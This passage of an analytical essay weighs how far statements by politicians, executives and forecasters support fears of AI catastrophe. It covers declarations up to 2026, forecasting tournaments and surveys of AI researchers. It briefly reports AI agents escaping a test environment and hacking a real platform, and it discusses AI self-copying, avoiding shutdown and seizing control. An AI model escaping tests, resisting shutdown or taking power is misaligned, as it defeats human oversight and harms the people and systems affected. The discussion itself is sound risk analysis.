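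FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published that October, was much more specific. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Their politics differ too much for party loyalty to explain their agreement, and a ban would require major sacrifices. But most of the well-known generalists who signed had left office or had never held it, so they would not have had to enforce the ban or answer to voters for its consequences.

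By December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses of the British Parliament had also called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In a statement organised by the campaign group ControlAI, which had briefed many of them, they warned that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security. They cited Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies who had named extinction as a risk.

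### 2026

In March 2026, a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former presidents and prime ministers warned in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) that the gap in governance was becoming a crisis. In July, Nobel laureates at an assembly in Rome on AI and nuclear war called for global safeguards, as Dumont (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*.

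Serving leaders became much more active in September. On 21 September, 22 of them signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. They wanted companies to test models before release, with independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They referred to "serious risks to safety and security" but didn't mention extinction.

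The call created no obligations, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The leaders also did not ask anyone to slow down. President Stubb of Finland, who launched the call with Norway's prime minister, preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Such an agency could impose real costs on AI companies, but in September the leaders agreed only to explore the idea.

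Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Amodei is a specialist with a commercial interest, and his statement shows only what the diplomats heard, not what they concluded. UN officials went further than most governments that month. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for FLI, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted companies to limit the use of AI systems to improve themselves until research had made this safe, according to another FLI statement (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive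 self improvement*, 2026).

President Trump's position is harder to describe. In mid-September, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the UN, he rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. By the end of that week, however, he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing.

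Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control. Trump now spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulation, but not regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He has also called the technology "almost completely good". A president's remarks during trade talks are weak evidence of what he believes. At most, Trump accepted that the subject deserves official attention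 and some precautions.

Between the two summits, President Macron of France brought governments and companies together for a remote meeting. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The signatories named "loss of control" among the risks that a common system of evaluation should cover. Developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. A French safety group complained that the agreement was too weak, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, and that Britain planned to make AI a leading priority of its 2027 presidency of the G20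 group of large economies.

Some American legislators wanted much more. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On 1 December, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI asked for limits on the power of superintelligence, and Anthropic asked for the pace of development to depend on safety measures. Both companies are specialists, so their requests don't show that generalists agree.

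### Why signatures cannot show what share of a group agrees

The number of signatures on a statement depends on much more than how many people agree with it. It is roughly

signatures = N × a × p × s

where N is the size of the group, a is the share of the group that the organisers asked, p is the share of those asked who agree, and s is the share of those agreeing who are willing to sign. Someone who wants to know what the group thinks needs p, but organisers usually publish only the total.

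Eleven former heads of state and ministers supported the Red Lines campaign. If half of those who agreed with it were willing to sign, then 22 of the people asked agreed. That is 2.2% if the organisers asked 1,000 such people, and 88% if they asked 25. The published count fits both cases equally well. Organisers are also likely to ask people they expect to say yes, so even the share of those asked who agreed might exaggerate support in the wider group.

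A long list can therefore be very weak evidence. Suppose there are 30,000 people whom a campaign would call prominent. If only 3% of them were worried about AI, that would still be 900 people, and an energetic organiser could probably get 300 signatures. The organiser could also get 300 if most of the 30,000 were worried, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Some of the same people might also have signed a statement that the fear of AI is exaggerated if someone had asked them to sign that first.

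When the size of a group is known, signatures show the minimum share of its members who support a statement. The British Parliament has about 1,450 members, so 100 signatures mean that at least 7% were willing to back ControlAI's statement in public. The other 93% may have disagreed, never read it, or agreed but disliked one phrase. A minister may also be unable to sign anything that her government hasn't approved.

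The two declarations of autumn 2026 show that a missing signature can be a misleading sign of how much danger a country's leaders see. Britain, France and Japan were absent from the September declaration, but all three signed the one in Paris seven weeks later, which was more explicit about loss of control. Meanwhile, 15 of the 20 countries represented in September, including Germany, Australia and Spain, were missing from the Paris list. So many governments are unlikely to have changed their minds in seven weeks. Who organised each declaration, and who attended, probably mattered more.

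A better survey would ask a random sample of legislators, senior officials or executives for the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity by a given date, and would report how many refused to answer. Yale surveyed people who had come to its event, the World Economic Forum surveys people it has selected, and neither asked for a probability. A campaign could also ask every member of a parliament to sign its statement, and publish the refusals along with the signatures. Until somebody does something like this, nobody can say whether most elites believe AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

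### Why elites became more concerned

Even a large and well-measured increase in concern among elites would be weak evidence of danger if they had adopted the opinions of AI scientists. Someone who had already considered the scientists' opinions would count them twice by also counting the elites'. Elite opinion is independent evidence only to the extent that elites weighed the case for themselves.

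Musk and Gates seem to have judged the question for themselves to some degree. Both recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. Both also spoke when many journalists described AI researchers as unworried, so they were not following what looked like specialist opinion. Hawking is a less clear case, because he had published a newspaper article on the subject with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two physicists. The three men probably drew on the same few arguments, so their opinions count for much less than three independent judgments.

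An economist writing for Econlib admitted that he knew nothing about AI and said he wouldn't be reassured until people like Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom were. Deferring to them may have been sensible, but his worry isn't independent evidence of the risk because it is based on theirs.

Politicians have mostly cited specialists. In 2016, Obama relied on his science advisers, who told him that general AI was a long way off. The British parliamentarians cited scientists and company heads. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Obama's calm and Sanders's alarm are compatible if each was repeating what the specialists he trusted thought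 at the time.

If politicians of different parties and countries defer to AI scientists, that is some evidence that elite common sense includes the view that AI scientists are worth listening to on this subject. It is not further evidence that the scientists are right. Politicians may also cite whichever scientists support what they already wanted to do.

The leaders who signed the September call said they were acting because AI systems had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real systems, and because leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July. On 8 September, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Within days, Amodei,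 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had called for slower development. A UN scientific panel published a brief on the loss of human control at the same time as the leaders' call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A prime minister advised in September would have heard about all of this at once, so the timing doesn't help to show how much the incidents and the warnings each contributed to the call.

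A leader's reaction to an incident also adds little for a reader who already knows about the incident. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can escape tests and do damage that nobody asked for. A reader who has already taken that evidence into account shouldn't count it again because 22 leaders found it alarming. A careful judgment of how much more likely such an attack makes the permanent loss of human control would help her, but neither the September call nor the Paris declaration contains one.

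A more favourable interpretation is that capable people may have weighed the argument years ago, accepted that AI would become dangerous once it was powerful enough, and waited for signs that this was getting close. Shulman attributed this view to Gates, and Muehlhauser, in his hopeful argument, predicted roughly what governments did in 2026. But a leader who had never thought about the argument and simply followed her advisers would have acted the same way at the same time. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know whether leaders could state the main objections, whether they had given a probability before the incidents, and whether any of them had disagreed with their advisers, but public statements rarely include these details.

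Suppose the 22 leaders relied heavily on the same warnings and news, so that the correlation between their errors was 0.5. By the formula for correlated judges, their agreement would be worth about as much as that of two independent people. The true correlation is unknown and could be lower, since the leaders have different advisers and interests, but it is very unlikely to be low enough for them to count as 22 independent opinions.

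### The record by date and by grade of concern

The table lists the main items and names the grade of concern where it is clear.

| Date | Who | Form | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Hawking, Musk, Gates | Remarks | Study; catastrophe possible |
| 2016 | Obama | Remark | Study, without urgency |
| May 2023 | Scientists, executives, some generalists | Signatures | Making extinction risk a global priority |
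| June 2023 | 119 chief executives | Survey | 42% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Official act | Study and cooperation |
| 2024–26 | World Economic Forum respondents | Surveys | AI harms of all kinds ranked fifth or sixth over ten years |
| September 2025 | 300 prominent people | Signatures | Binding limits on several dangers |
| October 2025 | Former officials, scientists, celebrities | Signatures | Costly action: a ban on superintelligence |
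| By December 2025 | Over 100 British parliamentarians | Signatures | Binding regulation |
| September 2026 | 22 political leaders | Official act | Testing, shared reporting, exploring an institution |
| September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Official act | Voluntary controls |
| September 2026 | United States and China | Official act | A dialogue and a safety channel |
| November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Official act | Evaluation and shutdown mechanisms, without penalties |
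| November 2026 | Ansari | Remark | Costly action: a pause and a ban |

Before 2023, famous people had made only scattered remarks about AI risk, so a person following Beckstead's procedure would have had little reason to think that trustworthy generalists as a group had a considered view. By late 2023, she could reasonably have said that they accepted the need for serious study, because governments with opposed interests had agreed on it at Bletchley. The official acts of 2026 strengthened that conclusion and also supported independent testing and keeping AI under human control.

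There is much less evidence that generalists think a catastrophe has a substantial probability. The Yale survey comes closest, but the executives were saying what AI had the potential to do, not how likely it was. The officials who signed declarations gave no figures, and politicians who mention a figure tend to take it from a scientist. What generalists have said so far is therefore consistent with a typical estimate of either 0.1% or 10%.

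A minority of unknown size supports action that would require sacrifices, and the people asking for the strongest measures tend to have the least power to impose them. The September call and the Paris declaration would place little burden on most of their signatories' countries, because American and Chinese companies would do much of the testing and face most of the delay. Neither the United States nor China signed either document. Both governments have agreed to discuss the danger, and the American government has accepted voluntary controls, but by December 2026 they had not agreed with each other to slow their companies down.

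## What generalists concluded after studying the case for AI risk

In two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, skilled forecasters read the case for AI risk, argued about it with people who believed it, and estimated the danger. The typical forecaster was about as unworried afterward as before. These projects provide better evidence than declarations and signatures, which rarely show whether the people behind them weighed the arguments about AI for themselves.

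### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran this tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on various threats to humanity, including AI. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in teams. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which scored participants on how well they predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They also offered prizes for good written arguments.

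Hadshar's summary, written with FRI, gives the median estimates of the superforecasters and of the roughly 30 AI specialists. A "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
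| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. So the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether it would then kill nearly everyone else.

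Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% under this assumption, while the specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was therefore still about 6 times the superforecasters', down from about 9 times.

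The superforecasters rejected the claim that extinction has a substantial probability, but they agreed that the danger deserves serious study. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters may have thought AI risk was getting too little attention for its size. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, they put nuclear weapons first in the later of two surveys.

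Discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

### Problems with the tournament as a test

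By Beckstead's test, the people who feared AI had failed to persuade a capable group of generalists. But the tournament wasn't a good opportunity to persuade anyone. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to Judea Pearl's work, which made the problem seem solvable, but he suspected the person had other objections that they never discussed.

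Other participants described similar difficulties in comments on FRI's announcement. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then he had forgotten the details and had to rely on his notes.

The experts may also have been unrepresentative of their fields. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* was an open call for volunteers on the EA Forum, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months discussing human extinction are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, so the superforecasters may not have heard the strongest case for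 AI risk.

The reciprocal scores seem to favour the sceptics, because the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of specialists (only five people). If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events, these estimates deserve extra weight. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

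Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This looks like the false consensus effect that Beckstead warned about. A worried person who imagines what generalists would think if they had her evidence will therefore probably overestimate how worried they would be.

Estimates this small also depend on how researchers ask for them. A commenter on the announcement noted that when FRI asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. An FRI employee guessed that the wording has less effect on people who are used to thinking about probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could lower an estimate from 0.38% to 0.1%.

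The tournament also ended just before the release of ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from AI rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. Scott Alexander calculated that the same proportional increase would raise the superforecasters' estimate to about 5%. But when FRI went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, they mostly didn't want to change their answers.

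### A smaller group with more time

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments. FRI examined this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved its members. Choosing them this way dealt with the complaint that nobody in the tournament could make the case for AI risk properly.

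The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff had chosen. Most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

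Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that would keep the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
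| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried. Five of them raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which is not an argument they learned from the sceptics.

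Each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms. For example, the sceptics understood instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without fully appreciating it. But the sceptics had studied the case for far longer than most ministers or executives ever will, so ignorance of the arguments is unlikely to explain their low estimates.

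FRI chose sceptics who had already discussed AI risk for months and remained unconvinced, so the project doesn't show how a generalist would react to the case when first hearing it. To learn how often careful people accept the argument, a researcher would need to recruit people before knowing their opinions.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar forecasts on some questions that people often assume divide them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being within the next thousand years.

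The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed much more about how soon AI would take control and what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. This fits the tournament results, where differing views on whether a few people in remote places would survive explained little of the disagreement.

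The sceptics doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that lead to human extinction, and they expected people to respond to warning signs. They also thought it would be very hard even for an advanced AI to kill everyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

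Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most promising was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and concerned participants less worried if it didn't. But on average, learning whether it had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

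One reason is that a single finding can't move a very low estimate far. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the strength of the better questions with a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. She would go up to 3.37% if it happened and down to 0.41% if it didn't. These numbers have to average out to her starting point:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

If the event happened, her odds would rise by a factor of about 3.5. A sceptic at 0.12% would need between four and five independent findings of that strength to reach the concerned group's 20%. People in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, but it could also keep a group's opinion from changing, with each member waiting for the others to change first.

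### Carlsmith's premises

Several sceptics objected that many separate things would have to go wrong before AI could destroy humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this objection easier to assess by dividing the argument for AI risk into premises and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. His argument concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their situation. Hadshar lists the following figures for 2070.

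| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |

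Carlsmith put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, which implies that about 37% of very damaging AI failures would end in one.

The sceptics in FRI's collaboration gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so they probably wouldn't have rejected the argument at its first premise. To get from 90% to 0.12%, they would have to give the remaining steps a combined probability of about 1 in 750. They could reach that by giving each of the other three premises, and the final step to catastrophe, a probability of about 19%. The comparison is rough because the definitions and dates differ, but it shows how someone can reach a very low estimate without finding any single step absurd.

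Multiplying probabilities like this can make an estimate too low, because the steps are related. For example, if companies have strong incentives to use a system that looks safe, they are more likely to miss signs that it isn't. Someone who judges each step separately may forget to raise the later probabilities to reflect this. One concerned participant also argued that survival, too, requires many things to go right. We therefore can't tell which outcome is more likely by counting steps unless we also know how likely each one is.

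### Essays, briefings and book endorsements

Other attempts to persuade people are much weaker evidence. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), Scott Alexander asked his blog's readers to read an essay about AI risk and answer questions about it. He divided them between two versions of the experiment by the first letter of their surnames. They could stop reading at any time, because he considered holding a reader's attention part of being persuasive. A month later, he asked them to take a short second survey, the *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*.

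But even a large and lasting effect would have revealed little about generalists. Alexander's readers chose to take part, and although he particularly invited people who thought the subject was stupid, he couldn't make them participate. One of his questions was how likely a superintelligent AI would be to come into conflict with human interests if nobody took precautions. Someone could answer "very likely" and still think that superintelligence is centuries away or that people will take precautions.

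The comments suggest that an essay is also a poor substitute for a conversation. One reader found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine superintelligent if all it wanted was to turn the universe into paperclips. Another replied that such a machine would spend most of its time on science, commerce and politics, because these would help it make more paperclips later. The first reader found this helpful but then asked why anyone would need such a machine when an efficient automated factory would do.

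Politicians are closer to the generalists Beckstead had in mind. Most of the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement after a briefing had probably not sought out the subject, so their signatures are some evidence that the case can persuade capable people from outside the field. The strength of this evidence depends on how many legislators declined to sign after the same briefing, and on whether those briefed also heard the best objections.

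People outside AI publicly endorsed a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. These endorsements are weaker evidence than the signatures, because publishers usually send a book to people likely to approve of it and print only the praise. Someone can also call a book clear or important without accepting its conclusion.

### Two readings of the failure to agree

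The sceptics' persistence may mean that careful generalists studied the argument and found it weak. They had good forecasting records, and at least in the second project they spent a long time on the subject and understood the other side. They raised specific objections rather than simply dismissing the idea as strange. They also took even a small risk seriously. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

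Alternatively, forecasters may rely on habits that work badly for unprecedented events. Superforecasters built their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and over such short periods it is usually right to assume that things will continue much as before. Alexander noticed that the tournament's two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with natural pandemics and global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe. In those cases, a forecaster has to decide which past events are relevant, and a good record on elections or oil prices doesn't show that she will choose well.

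Both groups used base rates. The concerned group compared AI's effect on humans with humans' effect on less intelligent species, and one of its members lowered his forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The sceptics compared AI with earlier technologies and failed predictions of doom. Each comparison has an obvious weakness, since humans weren't designed to be useful to other species and earlier technologies couldn't make plans.

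Some forecasters with very good records are also more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. A commenter on FRI's announcement mentions Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, but warns that its members may share the outlook of their communities. Another commenter, on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, guesses that Samotsvety's members have thought about AI for longer and know more about it. If so, further study might make other forecasters more worried, but it is equally possible that Samotsvety's members studied AI because they were already worried.

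Karger and colleagues suggest an explanation that would apply to both sides. When people expect no embarrassing feedback, they may look for evidence that supports what they already think. This fits their finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The explanation is a problem for Beckstead's proposal, which assumes that the people one wants to persuade are trying to be accurate.

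How much a worried person should change her mind depends on how she interprets the sceptics' resistance. Suppose careful people reject 40% of sound arguments of this kind and 80% of unsound ones. Then each independent rejection should halve her odds that the argument is sound. But if forecasters reject 90% of sound arguments for unprecedented disasters and 95% of unsound ones, each rejection should lower her odds by only about 5%. If she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the first rejection should lower her odds by about a quarter, which would reduce a probability of 30% to 24%. Further rejections from people with the same habits should have less effect. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

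Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and the tournament led him to lower it to between 20% and 25%, which reduces the odds by a third to a half. He admitted that the tournament had removed his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts, but he didn't lower his estimate further because of McCluskey's account of what the sceptics had argued. Beckstead would probably have told him to give more weight to the sceptics' conclusion and less to their reasons, which Alexander was judging by his own standards.

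### What would separate the two readings

To find out which interpretation is right, researchers need to know how well sceptical forecasters can tell sound arguments about unprecedented events from unsound ones. They could collect predictions from fields such as biology, energy and computing that rest on several steps of theory and can be checked within a few years. The forecasters would study the argument for each prediction and estimate how likely its conclusion is. Their rejection of the case for AI catastrophe would be strong evidence against it if they gave clearly higher probabilities to the predictions that came true, but would mean little if they gave low probabilities to nearly every prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute proposes a related study of whether people who trust theoretical arguments are more or less accurate.

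Progress in AI can't settle the matter by itself, because the sceptics already expected AI to become very capable this century. The tournament's short-term questions haven't settled it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

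Another useful test would be how sceptics respond to the kind of evidence they asked for. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real demonstration of AI systems causing harm, though it did not show that AI can copy itself and resist being shut down. FRI could ask the 22 participants for new estimates and compare the changes with what they had said such evidence would do. If the sceptics became more worried by roughly the amount they had predicted, that would show they respond to evidence as they said they would. If they instead found reasons why each new incident didn't count, that would support the view that their habits make them slow to recognise a new kind of danger. The same check should apply to the concerned group, whose members said they would become less worried if years passed without such dangerous abilities appearing.

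## AI specialists as the alternative, and who has forecast AI better

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists thought an AI catastrophe was several times as likely as the superforecasters did. If AI specialists are experts on this question in the way doctors are experts on medicine, generalists with lower estimates are making a mistake, and under elite common sense they should defer to the specialists. Before accepting that, a generalist would want to know how AI researchers formed their opinions and how well they have predicted developments in their own field.

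### What AI researchers have said since 2011

In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people who worked in or near AI. He asked how likely human extinction would be if someone built AI badly, meaning a self-modifying machine that nobody had proved safe. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, most of them seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes called the idea ludicrous and answered zero, and Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%. But Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought our survival would depend on whether our "robot masters" kept some of us around. Twenty of the 37 gave full sets of dates, and their median for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, so the group's lack of concern didn't come from thinking the technology was centuries away.

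The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group, which Muehlhauser mentions in *Is my view contrarian?*, was the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Respondents put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. A bad outcome can be far less severe than extinction, so this doesn't show that they were more worried than Kruel's experts.

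AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has run larger surveys since 2016, repeating most of the questions. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. The table combines figures from AI Impacts, Grace's *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

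| Survey taken | Researchers | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or something similar | Even odds of machines beating humans at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 355 | about 20% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, but they reflect what researchers thought before that summer's incidents. The mean estimate was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high answers. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

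The same survey covers all three grades of concern. Of the respondents, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. About half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which most people would call substantial. They were divided on costly action such as slowing development. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A generalist who deferred to AI researchers would therefore support more safety research and put the risk at around 10%, but would not be committed to any particular view about slowing down.

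AI researchers also worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can consistently give a disaster a 10% chance and worry more about harms she thinks are nearly certain, but anyone who quotes the 10% figure should know about this result too.

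### Who answered, and what they were answering

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey didn't reply. If those worried about AI were more likely to respond, the estimates of extinction risk are too high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser argues that this bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction.

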